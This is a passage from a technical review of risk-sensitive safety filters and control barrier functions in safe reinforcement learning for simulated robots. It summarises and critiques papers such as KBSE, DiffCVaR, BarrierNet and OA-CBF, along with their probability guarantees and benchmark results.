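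Lederer and colleagues prove that the backup policy satisfies the condition for some θ and m if at least one policy does better than leaving the cost at its current level forever. By the definition of V,

V(x) = c(x) + ρE[V(next)], so E[V(next)] = (V(x) − c(x))/ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a constant cost would add up to 10c(x). Suppose the backup policy achieves 5c(x) or less. Then c(x) is at least V(x)/5, and E[V(next)] is at most 0.8V(x)/0.9, so the expected value falls by at least 11% per step. Since entropic risk approaches the mean for small θ, some small θ satisfies the risk condition too. (The full theorem allows a constant offset in the cost and compensates by requiring a larger ĉ.)

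Inside the set, the backup policy's action always satisfies the constraint, so the filter always has at least one permitted action. Hand-designed barriers often lack this property. But the theorem shows only that the failure probability is below 1. If the condition holds only for values with θm = 0.01, the bound on the probability of leaving the set in one step is 99%.

The guaranteed probability of staying in the set for K steps is (1 − δ)ᴷ, which shrinks as K grows and is only 0.6% for δ = 5% and K = 100. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires θm to be about 7.6. For disturbances with a known maximum size, the journal version gives a bound that holds for all time. It covers the set with a grid of points and adds up the failure bounds at those points, so the total grows with the number of points. Under the paper's formula, a grid spacing that needs 200 points for two state variables needs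 about 10²⁷ points for 17 state variables. The exponent that replaces θm would then have to exceed 63 for the total failure bound to fall below 1.

### An obstacle and a speed limit

Lederer and colleagues first simulated a vehicle that had to reach a target on the far side of a round obstacle. They worked out the backup policy and V by hand, so this test shows how the risk condition behaves but not how well V can be learned. The vehicle's model was uncertain only in the vertical direction. Tightening the threshold from 48.8 to 15 kept the vehicle well away from the obstacle on all sides. With the original threshold and θ = 10, the vehicle stayed away from the top and bottom of the obstacle, where the uncertainty could cause a collision, but passed close to the sides.

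The second test used Half-Cheetah, a standard simulation of a two-dimensional running robot with six joints. The reward favoured speed, but the safety constraint limited forward speed to 2. The robot's body mass was uncertain. The safety cost was forward speed plus 10, so the backup policy learned to run backwards as fast as it could.

The researchers tried θ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with thresholds between 605 and 615, and averaged the results over five random seeds of 100 steps each. A larger θ or a lower threshold reduced both the violations and the reward. A rival filter, which used a model to plan ten steps ahead, had about as many violations as the learned filter did with a high θ and a high threshold, but earned less reward. Lederer and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the rival's harder optimisation problem, so the difference may come more from the solver than from planning ahead.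 The 2023 version had three seeds and no rival filter. At its most permissive settings, the filter lowered the reward without reducing the number of violations, which the researchers took as a sign that it made the violations smaller.

The probability bound provides little assurance in this test. A one-step bound of 5% needs m = 30 at θ = 0.1, which is three times the whole range of thresholds tested, and m = 300 at θ = 0.01. The filter also enforced the risk condition only through a penalty, so it could violate the condition. The results support using θ and the threshold to trade speed against violations, but they do not support any particular failure probability.

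### Agents that cannot see each other's actions

When several robots share a space, the next value of h depends on what all of them do. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, consider agents that know each other's current states but must choose their actions separately. The joint condition is

Ent_θ(h(next)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) + ε

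where ε is a small extra margin. Say two robots drive towards each other in a corridor, one metre apart, with steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.2. Without noise or an extra margin, they may close the gap at a combined speed of 2 m/s.

Each robot can assume that the other will act in the most dangerous way possible. If each has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, each must then limit itself to 0.5 m/s. Alternatively, both can stay close to a joint backup policy, such as standing still, and split the spare margin equally, which permits 1 m/s each. The first rule keeps the pair safe even if only one robot follows it, but it may leave a robot with no permitted action, as happens in the corridor below 75 cm if the robots cannot reverse. The second rule always permits an action, but both robots must follow it.

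Each agent therefore uses the worst-case rule if it can find an action that satisfies that rule, and otherwise stays near the backup policy. The agents don't need to tell each other which rule they are using, because the whole group is safe as long as at least one of them finds such an action. If none does, they all stay near the backup policy, which also keeps the group safe.

Staying near the backup policy is the less restrictive rule in the corridor, but in general it can be very restrictive. The rule divides the margin by the number of agents and by worst-case estimates of how strongly actions affect h, and it keeps agents near the backup policy even when they are far from danger.

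Lederer and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, two agents pulled a third mass on springs towards position 1.75, and all three had to stay within a distance of 2 from the origin. The task policies alone overshot this limit, but with the filter the agents slowed down and mostly stayed within it over 20 runs. Reward and violations were close to those of the 2023 filter, which chooses all the actions centrally. In the second simulation, two to four agents moved towards the origin while staying at least 0.2 apart. Over ten runs per setting, violations fell as θ rose, while tracking error increased only for the group of four. Larger groups had more violations.

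The guarantee for K steps is no help in these tests because they used ε = 0. It is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, equal to a term for the first step times (1 − e^(−θε))ᴷ⁻¹, so with ε = 0 it is zero for any run longer than one step. A larger ε would not have helped much in the spring test. With θ = 1 and a threshold of 5, h can never exceed 5, so the one-step failure bound can't fall below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the guarantee over 100 steps would be about 51% at best. The filter also estimated its risk measure from five samples, which miss a 5% event 77% of the time.

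### A barrier that bounds the whole run

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability of failure over a whole run directly. Their barrier B is never negative and has the opposite sign to h, so high values mean danger. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B is at most η at the start of the run.
- B is at least ν, a number larger than η, in every unsafe state.
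- At each step, B rises by at most a on average.

A theorem that Harold Kushner published in 1967 then gives

P(the run reaches an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ (η + aT)/ν

If a run ends when it first reaches an unsafe state, or after T steps if it never does, the expected value of B at the end is at most η + aT. Because B is at least ν in every unsafe state and never negative elsewhere, that expected value is also at least ν times the probability of failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most (η + aT)/ν. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and T = 1,000, this bound is 15% if a = 0.0001, but 105%, and so useless, if a = 0.001.

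The algorithm, KBSE, builds B as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on states the agent has visited. It chooses the weights by regression on labels that mark each state as safe or unsafe. B therefore describes the current state and, unlike V, does not predict what will happen later. To estimate the average rise in B without a model, KBSE takes a weighted average of B over recorded next states, with more weight on transitions that began from a similar state and action. This estimate is called a conditional mean embedding. When the barrier flags an action, KBSE fits a linear model to recent transitions and picks the nearest action for which the predicted B(next) is at most ν.

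Majumdar and colleagues compared KBSE with four algorithms that adjust a penalty multiplier during training. The table shows the results for KBSE and the highest-reward baseline on each task.

| Task | KBSE reward | KBSE cost | Best baseline reward | Its cost | KBSE's guaranteed safety | Violations in KBSE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −165 | 7.8 | −120 | 4.2 | 64.3% | 4,211 |
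| Mountain Car | 93.0 | 18.2 | 94.0 | 12.8 | 57.2% | 342 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 97.2% | 24 |
| Hopper | 3,204 | 0 | 2,992 | 0 | 95.8% | 5,250 |
| Walker | 3,820 | 0 | 2,042 | 21.2 | 91.5% | 7,289 |
| Ant | 5,820 | 0 | 1,404 | 50.0 | 72.9% | 105,113 |
| Humanoid | 5,483 | 0 | 5,470 | 0 | 87.2% | 923 |

KBSE was far better on Walker and Ant, two simulated legged robots. On Pendulum it had the lowest reward of the five methods, and on Mountain Car the highest cost. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the short training on these small tasks left little room for improvement. During training on Ant, KBSE still recorded over 100,000 violations and took more than twice as long as any baseline.

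### A critic that looks half a second ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label a state safe if the robot does not fall within a short, fixed horizon of H steps, and train a critic h to predict the label. The training loss gives more weight to unsafe states closer to the fall, because a fall many steps later may have had another cause. A second term in the loss penalises the critic when its output drops faster along a safe run than a barrier inequality allows, and a third term keeps the output smooth.

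They train an ensemble of these critics and take the CVaR of its predictions, which is the average of the most pessimistic ones. Because this average is taken over networks rather than possible outcomes, it measures epistemic uncertainty, not randomness in the outcomes.

The shield approximates h(next) as a linear function of the action. This turns the barrier inequality into a single linear constraint, so a formula can give the nearest permitted action without a solver. One version of the critic takes the action as an input, so the shield needs no model of the robot's dynamics. Since the formula is differentiable, training can pass gradients through the shield. An extra loss trains the policy to propose actions closer to the shielded ones, to discourage it from repeatedly proposing actions that the shield overrules.

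The formula also includes a slack term, which weakens the correction when the ensemble disagrees. With a one-dimensional action, a slack penalty of 1, and h changing by one unit per unit of action, a required correction of r becomes r/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the ensemble. The shield therefore makes the full correction at σ = 0, half of it at σ = 1, and a fifth at σ = 2. This can be justified because critics that disagree may also give the wrong direction for the correction. But in the example run that Ju and colleagues plot, disagreement peaked just when predicted safety dropped sharply, so the slack weakened the correction most when the robot most needed it.

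Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground. They tested it on flat and uneven ground, with either random noise in its actions or sudden pushes. One baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained with randomised physics. The other added a shield based on a neural control barrier function, which constrains only the next step. Plain PPO's success rate fell sharply even at low rates of action noise. Both shields raised the success rate, and the receding-horizon shield had the highest in all four settings. Its advantage over plain PPO was larger on uneven ground.

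Of the horizons tested, 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise. A longer horizon gives earlier warning, but it also makes the labels noisier and the critic more cautious in unfamiliar conditions. The robot tended to do worse with 50 steps than with moderate horizons.

### Failures are the rarest data

The main objection to learned barriers is that a critic is accurate only where it has data, and a good policy produces very few failures. Suppose a robot falls once in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. With a 25-step horizon, only 25 of its million states are labeled unsafe, and a critic that classifies every state as safe is 99.9975% accurate.

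To address this, Ju and colleagues store unsafe states in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it, so the critic keeps training on old failures as the policy improves. This helps the critic detect danger, but it also inflates the estimated risk. If half of each batch came from the 25 unsafe states, the critic would put the chance of a fall at about 99.8% for a state where the true chance is 1%. The paper describes the output as a probability of remaining safe, but without a correction it is better read as a warning score. The ensemble is their other safeguard, though its members can all make the same mistakes.

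Lederer and colleagues reply that their results still hold if the error in V is small enough, and that an imperfect backup policy only requires a larger ĉ. This is true, but they don't say how small the error must be. If the learned V is too low by at most e, the failure bound rises from e^(−θm) to e^(−θ(m − e)). With θm = 3, an error of half the margin m raises the bound from 5% to 22%, and an error equal to the margin raises it to 100%. In the Half-Cheetah test, a 1% error in V would be about 6, more than half the range of thresholds tested. The backup policy there learned to run backwards, so its own runs would seldom have reached speeds near +2, where V must be accurate for the filter to work.

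A better defence is that the method requires a model of the dynamics. A designer who can sample plausible dynamics can start simulated runs anywhere, including just short of a failure, and generate as many failures as the critic needs. The scarce data are then those used to build the model. The distributed version also relies on simulation. Its value network was trained on 20,000 samples, or 100,000 for four agents, but its theorem assumes that the learned h is exact.

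Only Majumdar and colleagues include an explicit error term in the guarantee. With 95% confidence and the kernel they use, the error in the expected next value of B is at most 3.45/√N times the norm of B, where N is the number of samples. The norm is at least as large as B's highest value. In states where B is already at its minimum, B cannot fall to offset the error, so the allowance a generally has to cover the whole error. Keeping the error's contribution to the failure bound below 5 percentage points over 1,000 steps would require almost five billion samples.

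On that basis, the guarantees in the table look too high for runs of 1,000 steps, the length of most of KBSE's test runs. The printed formula for the allowance a may be part of the reason. The theorem requires a to be large enough for every state when the agent takes the best action there, but the formula takes the smallest value over states and the largest over actions. If the code does the same, the guarantees are overstated. KBSE's filter also checks only that B(next) stays at or below ν, which does not ensure that B rises by at most a on average.

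The error bound has a further weakness where failures are rare, because it is the same for a state the agent has visited a thousand times as for one it has never seen. The bound can be uniform because it assumes that the samples are independent and that the true dynamics belong to a particular family of smooth functions. Neighbouring steps of a run are not independent, and drawing them at random from a buffer does not make them so. A robot's motion can also change abruptly when a foot slips or hits a stair, which a smooth function describes poorly.

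All of these tests took place in simulation, where a failure does no damage. Ju and colleagues suggest fine-tuning their critic on data from a real robot, but collecting new unsafe examples would require the robot to fall.

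## Letting the agent choose its risk level

Most of the designs so far fix the degree of caution before the robot moves, but no single setting suits a robot that crosses an empty corridor and then a dense crowd. A β small enough to keep the robot cautious in the corridor may rule out every action in the crowd, while a β large enough for the crowd allows unnecessary risk in the corridor. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested fixed settings on a simulated robot that had to cross a 12-metre square among five moving obstacles. With β fixed at 0.01, the CVaR filter ran out of permitted actions in all but one of 120 obstacle layouts. With β fixed at 0.99, which makes the filter check little more than the mean, the robot reached its goal in 57.5% of layouts, collided in 10.8%, and ran out of permitted actions in the rest.

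Some researchers conclude that β, or another setting with the same effect, should change with the situation. They disagree about whether a fixed rule or a trained network should choose its value.

### The least risk that leaves an action

The rule of Wang and colleagues takes as little risk as possible at each step:

β_now = the smallest β ≤ β_max for which some action satisfies CVaR_β(h(next)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

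The controller tries a list of β values in parallel and uses the smallest one that permits an action. CVaR rises with β, so an action that passes at a low β also passes at β_max. The safety guarantee for a filter fixed at β_max (0.5 in the tests) therefore still holds. If no action passes even at β_max, the rule cannot select a β.

They also enlarge the barrier around obstacles that are getting closer:

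h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − R²(1 + Δ)

Here p and p_obs are the positions of the robot and the obstacle, and R is the required distance. Δ is 1 if the two are heading straight for each other, falls with the cosine of the angle as the approach becomes more oblique, and is 0 if they are moving apart. The required distance therefore grows by up to 41%, so the robot starts to turn earlier. The formula does not include speed, so an obstacle closing at 2 m/s gets the same required distance as one closing at 0.5 m/s, although it leaves the robot a quarter of the time to react.

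Part of the enlarged zone is spare room, so the rule can use a β above 0.5 inside the zone and still satisfy the original condition on the true distance. The proof assumes the next value of Δ is known, although that value depends on where the obstacle will move.

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. A run counts as feasible if the filter had a permitted action at every step.

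| Risk level | Barrier | Success | Collisions | Feasible runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Enlarged zone | 91.7% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive | Plain distance | 85.9% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | Enlarged zone | 68.1% | 0.7% | 68.9% |
| Fixed at 0.99 | Enlarged zone | 74.1% | 5.2% | 79.3% |

From any given position, β = 0.99 permits every action that a smaller β permits. Yet the filter with β = 0.99 left the robot with no permitted action in a fifth of runs, and the adaptive filter never did. The adaptive filter's advantage must therefore come from earlier in the run, when its tighter restrictions kept the robot away from positions where no action would be permitted.

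The rule raises β only to find a permitted action, never to help the agent make progress. Suppose the robot at the wall, with slips of 5 cm, cannot reverse. If the lowest β on the list is 0.01, the speed limit reaches zero at a gap of 0.67 m. If the robot is any closer, the rule raises β just enough to permit standing still, so the robot stops driving forward. At β = 0.5 it could approach to 0.20 m. Under this rule, the robot would never reach a charging socket half a metre from the wall, even if its designer accepted the risk.

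*DiffCVaR* (Wang et al.) gives two other reasons for replacing the rule with a learned policy. Such rules are hard to tune when obstacles can behave in several ways, and estimating CVaR from samples takes a lot of computation. In its benchmark, with 20 obstacles and a robot that has to steer, the adaptive rule succeeded in 52.0% of episodes and the fixed-risk CVaR filter in 54.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

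### Passing a gradient through the filter

To learn a setting inside a filter, a training algorithm needs to know how a small change in that setting would change the robot's action. A differentiable safety layer supplies this information. Suppose the filter minimises ½‖u − u_p‖² subject to one linear constraint aᵀu ≥ b, where u_p is the proposed action, and a and b contain the barrier's terms. When the constraint binds, the solution satisfies two equations:

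u − u_p = λa and aᵀu = b

The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint pushes the action away from the proposal. These equations are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. Differentiating them gives linear equations for the change in u. If only u_p and b change, the result is

du = (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²) du_p + (a/‖a‖²) db

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket deletes the part of du_p that points along a, the direction in which the filter corrects the action, and keeps the rest. When the constraint does not bind, du is simply du_p.

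If the robot proposes 3 m/s and the filter allows at most 2 m/s, a slightly different proposal would still produce 2 m/s, so the gradient of the action with respect to the proposal is zero. Training through a differentiable filter therefore does not, by itself, lead the agent to propose lower speeds when the filter overrides it. The action does change with the limit, however, so training can adjust β, the decay rate or a safety margin. With the CVaR filter from the running example, raising β from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the speed limit at one metre from 0.97 to 1.01 m/s.

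*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) presents a differentiable layer for machines subject to an unknown disturbance, such as a slope that slows a robot. Gaussian processes estimate the disturbance from data. The layer requires the barrier inequality to hold for every disturbance within a chosen number of standard deviations of the estimate, for example two. Since the inequality is linear in the disturbance, checking the corners of this range is enough. The range narrows as data accumulate, so the layer becomes less cautious, but the number of standard deviations stays fixed.

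Emam and colleagues train their agent with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With an ordinary filter, the algorithm evaluates the proposed action and treats the filter's correction as part of the environment. Near danger, that correction can change abruptly, which makes the environment hard to learn. They instead train the critic on the corrected action and pass the actor's gradient back through the quadratic program.

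They tested this in two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. The differentiable layer on its own learned only slightly faster than an ordinary filter when a wheeled robot moved among round obstacles, which they attribute to the smooth corrections that round obstacles produce. In the other task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a lane, and the filter could make it brake or accelerate sharply. The differentiable layer needed far fewer episodes in this task, and the agent with an ordinary filter failed to learn a useful policy in several runs. No safety violations occurred in either task.

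The trained policies did not transfer well to new obstacle layouts. The wheeled robot trained with the differentiable layer reached its goal in 17% of 200 new layouts, compared with 21% for the ordinary filter. Its critic had learned to give low values to the places where the training obstacles stood. Emam and colleagues fixed this by calculating future value from the next action without the filter's correction, so that the critic learned the task as if no obstacles lay ahead. The filter still corrected the robot's actual actions. This change raised the completion rate to 63%, compared with 81% for an agent trained without obstacles. On a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter, it raised the rate from 52% to 69%.

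### Learning how fast to approach

In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) use gradients to change the barrier condition itself. They think CBFs are usually too conservative, so they add terms that depend on the robot's surroundings and train them together with the neural controller. BarrierNet uses higher-order CBFs, which suit machines whose input affects h only indirectly, as a car's accelerator affects its distance from an obstacle. They tested it on merging traffic and on robot navigation in two and three dimensions.

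The guarantee can still hold when the condition changes over time. If the network picks a new decay rate γ_t between 0 and 1 at each step, the discrete barrier's lower bound on h becomes (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…(1 − γ_k) times the starting value, which is still never negative. But if braking is limited, there may be steps where no available action satisfies the condition.

If the speed limit is v ≤ αh and the robot travels exactly at that limit, it must decelerate at αv. With a maximum deceleration of 0.5 m/s², a robot travelling at 1 m/s needs α to be at most 0.5 per second, so it must start slowing at least 2 m from the wall. At 0.25 m/s, it can use α = 2 per second and start slowing at 12.5 cm. If the network picks α = 2 per second at 1 m/s, the filter has no solution when the robot reaches the limit.

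In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) object to networks that output a barrier parameter directly, because a network can be overconfident in situations that were rare in its training data, and a bad parameter immediately changes which actions the filter permits. Their method, OA-CBF, instead uses a network to evaluate candidate parameters. It builds on *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2024), whose method already discarded low-confidence predictions.

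OA-CBF learns from simulated runs with known outcomes rather than by reinforcement learning. At each update, it samples candidate parameters near the current ones and removes any whose safe set excludes the robot's current state. For each remaining candidate, three networks predict a risk score and how long the robot would make little progress towards its goal. The method discards a candidate if the networks' predictions differ too much. It also requires the CVaR of the predicted risk score, at β = 0.05, to be below a threshold for all three networks. It then chooses the remaining candidate with the best predicted progress.

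The disagreement test addresses epistemic uncertainty, and the CVaR test addresses randomness. Kim and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, calibrating it on held-out data so that at least 95% of runs that resemble the training data should stay below it throughout. This limits false alarms, but not how often the networks agree on a wrong answer in an unfamiliar situation.

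The table gives results from 100 trials per method on two simulated tasks. A trial fails if the agent collides or the filter has no solution. Times cover only the trials that reached the goal.

| Method | Wheeled robot: failures | Time | Car among moving obstacles: failures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, cautious | 0% | 31.1 s | 0% | 19.9 s |
| Fixed, aggressive | 39% | 10.3 s | 84% | 4.2 s |
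| BarrierNet | 60% | 8.1 s | 75% | 4.0 s |
| OA-CBF | 0% | 10.8 s | 1% | 9.8 s |

With the cautious setting, the car never collided but reached its goal in only 85% of trials.

For the wheeled robot, OA-CBF used a controller that plans several steps ahead, whereas BarrierNet planned only for the current step, so a better comparison is with a planner that optimises the decay parameters at every step without learning. Like OA-CBF, that planner had no failures, but it took 29.2 seconds, and learning cut this time by nearly two-thirds. In the car task, OA-CBF and BarrierNet both used one-step filters, which makes the difference in their failures more convincing.

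The results also depend on how the network represents the obstacles. When Kim and colleagues replaced a network that processes all visible obstacles with one that processes only the closest, the wheeled robot's failure rate rose from 0% to 11%.

They also simulated an aircraft that starts at 20 m/s, slows down and lands vertically. OA-CBF kept the parameters low at high speed and raised them as the aircraft slowed, as the braking calculation suggests. The aircraft reached its goal in about 10 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds with cautious fixed parameters. With aggressive fixed parameters, it crashed into an obstacle. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only in simulation, and that where training data are thin, the disagreement test may reject most candidates and make the controller slow again.

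### How DiffCVaR sets risk for each obstacle

DiffCVaR, by Wang and colleagues, combines a differentiable filter with a CVaR barrier and lets a reinforcement learning agent set the risk level β. At each step, the policy receives the positions and velocities of the obstacles over the last three time steps. It outputs a nominal action (a speed and a turning rate), along with a risk level βᵢ and an extra safety margin ΔRᵢ for each obstacle i. A quadratic program then finds the action closest to the nominal one among those that satisfy the resulting constraints.

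The constraints allow for obstacles that may behave in very different ways. A pedestrian might walk straight on or suddenly turn left or right, which a single Gaussian distribution describes badly. The model therefore uses a Gaussian mixture, with one Gaussian, or mode, for each behaviour. In the tests, the forward mode had a probability of 60% and the two sideways modes 20% each.

Within one mode m, the barrier margin H is Gaussian. Its mean μ_m(u) is linear in the action, and its standard deviation σ_m does not depend on the action. The CVaR condition for that mode is

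μ_m(u) − κ(βᵢ)σ_m ≥ 0

where κ(β) is the number of standard deviations that CVaR requires, such as 2.063 at β = 0.05. Once the policy has chosen βᵢ, κ is a fixed number and the condition is a linear inequality in u. With three modes for each of the three nearest obstacles, the quadratic program has nine such inequalities. The CVaR of the whole mixture would require a numerical search for its quantile at every step.

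If the chance of a negative margin is at most βᵢ in every mode, it is also at most βᵢ overall, because the overall chance is a weighted average. The paper also describes the mode-by-mode condition as sufficient for the CVaR of the whole mixture, which is not true in general. Suppose the margin is always zero in one mode, and in another, equally likely mode it has a mean of 4.1 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. At β = 0.05, both modes have a CVaR of zero. But the worst 5% of all outcomes consists of the second mode's negative margins and zeros from the first, so its average, the mixture's CVaR, is about −0.14 cm. This does not affect the bound on the probability, which the paper's safety proof uses.

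The extra margin ΔRᵢ increases the required distance from obstacle i. It cannot be negative, so the policy can use it only to tighten the constraint. It serves the same purpose as the enlarged zone in the 2025 rule, but the policy learns when to apply it.

In the tests, the risk levels for the three nearest obstacles always added up to 0.5, so the agent decided how to divide the risk but not how much to take in total. With equal shares, each mode needs a mean margin of 1.50 standard deviations. If the agent gives 0.4 to one obstacle and 0.05 to each of the others, the requirement falls to 0.97 for the first and rises to 2.06 for the others. The robot can then pass closer to the first obstacle while keeping further away from the other two.

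During training, gradients pass through the quadratic program to all three kinds of output. When a constraint overrides the nominal action, the agent can still learn from the effect of βᵢ and ΔRᵢ.

### How DiffCVaR performed

Wang and colleagues trained the policy among 20 simulated obstacles, which moved at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s and did not avoid the robot. They tested each method on 50 episodes for each of 10 random seeds. They then tested four of the methods in two new settings, one with 30 obstacles and one with obstacles of radius 0.5 m instead of 0.4 m.

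| Method | Success, 20 obstacles | Collisions, 20 obstacles | Success, 30 obstacles | Success, larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| BarrierNet | 83.2% | 16.2% | – | – |
| Plain reinforcement learning with a later CVaR filter | 65.0% | 35.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 41.8% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| CBF-QP without a risk measure | 57.0% | 43.0% | – | – |
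| Fixed-risk CVaR filter | 54.6% | 45.4% | 40.4% | 47.2% |

DiffCVaR's lead over the other methods is far too large to be due to chance. The two methods trained through a differentiable layer did much better than the agent that received its filter after training. The fixed-risk filter did about as well as the CBF-QP, so CVaR alone made no clear difference. The paper gives no results for BarrierNet in the two changed settings, so it does not show that DiffCVaR adapts to them better than its closest rival.

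DiffCVaR also had better information than BarrierNet. The simulator gave it the true parameters of the mixture, whereas BarrierNet assumes that obstacles move predictably. Wang and colleagues used the true parameters to isolate the effect of the safety layer, and suggest that a learned motion predictor could supply them on a real robot. The tests do not measure the effect of the errors such a predictor would make.

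When fast obstacles make the quadratic program infeasible, DiffCVaR relaxes the constraints with slack variables. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the collisions of optimisation-only methods to infeasible programs. If those methods had no slack variables, part of DiffCVaR's advantage over them comes from the slack rather than from learned risk levels.

In a further test, the researchers fixed the risk shares, the extra margin or both, and also trained an agent without the safety layer.

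| Risk shares | Extra margin | Success | Collisions | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 97.0% | 2.6% | 14.4 s |
| Fixed | Learned | 92.0% | 7.6% | 13.0 s |
| Learned | Fixed | 85.4% | 14.0% | 13.0 s |
| Fixed | Fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% | 12.8 s |
| No safety layer | – | 80.4% | 19.6% | 6.4 s |

The learned margin contributed more than the learned risk shares. Fixing the margin lowered the success rate by 11.6 percentage points, and fixing the shares lowered it by 5.0. When the margin was fixed, learning the shares added only 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error. This fits the paper's explanation that a larger margin gives the robot time and space to act on its assessment of risk.

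The ablation figures do not match the main comparison. The full method has the same success and collision rates in both tables, but its average return rises from 2.38 in the main table to 3.21 in the ablation, and its travel time from 6.9 to 14.4 seconds. In the two changed settings it took 16.3 and 14.5 seconds, which suggests the longer time is correct. If so, the robot avoids collisions partly by taking more than twice as long as an agent without the layer, and the paper's claim that travel times are comparable does not hold.

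Plain reinforcement learning's success rate also differs between the tables, at 58.2% in the main comparison and 80.4% in the ablation. The paper describes the ablation version as using the graph-based observation, which may explain the difference. In that case, more than half of DiffCVaR's 39-point lead over plain reinforcement learning comes from how the network represents the crowd, not from the barrier or the risk levels.

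### Buying speed with risk

An agent that sets its own risk level may learn to loosen its safety constraints. When a constraint keeps the robot from taking its proposed action, a higher βᵢ lets it move closer to that action. If the action earns more reward, training raises βᵢ until the expected loss from collisions outweighs the gain. A learned β therefore reintroduces the trade between safety and reward that the designer added the barrier to prevent.

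In DiffCVaR, the agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for a collision, and earns 2 points for every metre of progress. Just before the goal, colliding instead of reaching it would leave the agent 40 points worse off, so it should accept one extra percentage point of collision risk for any gain above 0.4 points.

However, this reward gives the agent little reason to hurry. The progress points add up to twice the distance covered towards the goal, regardless of speed, and only the discount factor makes an early arrival worth more. The low collision rate is therefore little evidence of how an agent would behave if it lost points for each second, as a delivery company might want.

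The budget limits how much risk the agent can accept in exchange for reward, because the sum of the risk levels cannot exceed 0.5, however large the reward. The tests fixed the sum at exactly 0.5, so the agent could relax one constraint only by tightening another.

This answers the objection well in principle, but 0.5 is a loose cap. Under the Gaussian formula, it allows about a 20% chance at each step that at least one of the three barrier inequalities fails, and this risk accumulates over a trajectory. The cap also does not apply when slack variables relax the constraints. Wang and colleagues report no results for a smaller cap. If it were 0.05, split equally among the modes, each mode would need a margin of 2.49 standard deviations instead of 1.50. The robot might then have no permitted action in a dense crowd, as happened with the filter that fixed β at 0.01.

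## Whether barriers and risk signals steady or disturb learning

A robot that crashes during training may lose the rest of its episode, or fill its data with situations a good policy would never meet. A safety filter prevents most of this, so its supporters expect faster and steadier learning. Critics object that the filter also misleads the agent. If the agent proposes 3 m/s and the filter slows the robot to 2 m/s, the agent learns from the result of an action it did not choose. Adding a risk signal raises two more concerns. The filter's limits may shift while the agent is still learning them, and a tail objective uses only a small part of the data.

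### Which action goes into the data

Most algorithms store each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. With a filter, the recorded action can be either the one the agent proposed or the one the robot carried out. For example, when the robot is one metre from the wall, with γ = 0.2 and no noise, the agent proposes 3 m/s, the filter lowers this to 2 m/s, and the robot ends the step 0.8 m from the wall.

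If the algorithm stores 3 m/s, the critic learns that driving at 3 m/s leaves a gap of 0.8 m, which is true only while the filter is running. If it stores 2 m/s, the record matches what the robot did, but the critic gets no data about 3 m/s, so its estimate for that speed could be very inaccurate.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that whether to store the agent's proposed action or the one the filter executes depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own data, have to store the proposed action, because their updates make a stored action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a Gaussian with a mean of 3 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the filter executes 2 m/s instead of a typical proposal of 3.2 m/s. When the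 basic update adjusts the mean, it weights a stored speed u by (u − 3)/0.2², which is 5 for the proposed speed and −25 for the executed one. This policy would propose a speed that low only about once in 3.5 million draws, yet storing it would outweigh the agent's own data. Off-policy algorithms can learn from another policy's actions, so they may store either one.

### Many proposals, one executed action

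Whichever action the algorithm stores, every proposal above 2 m/s has the same result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It does little harm if 2 m/s is the best speed. It is a problem if the robot should slow to 1.5 m/s to make a turn, because a policy that proposes speeds close to 3 m/s always gets 2 m/s and has no data showing that a lower proposal would be better.

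Markgraf and colleagues compare the two designs that Emam and colleagues tested. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions. An accurate critic then assigns the same value to every proposal above 2 m/s, so the actor has no gradient to follow there. If the filter is a differentiable layer in the policy, the critic evaluates executed actions, and the gradient vanishes during backpropagation through the filter.

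In theory the two designs have the same optimum. They also make identical updates at every step if the algorithm uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. The filter's position does not change these updates because both designs train on the same states and rewards, and both adjust the probability of the proposed action.

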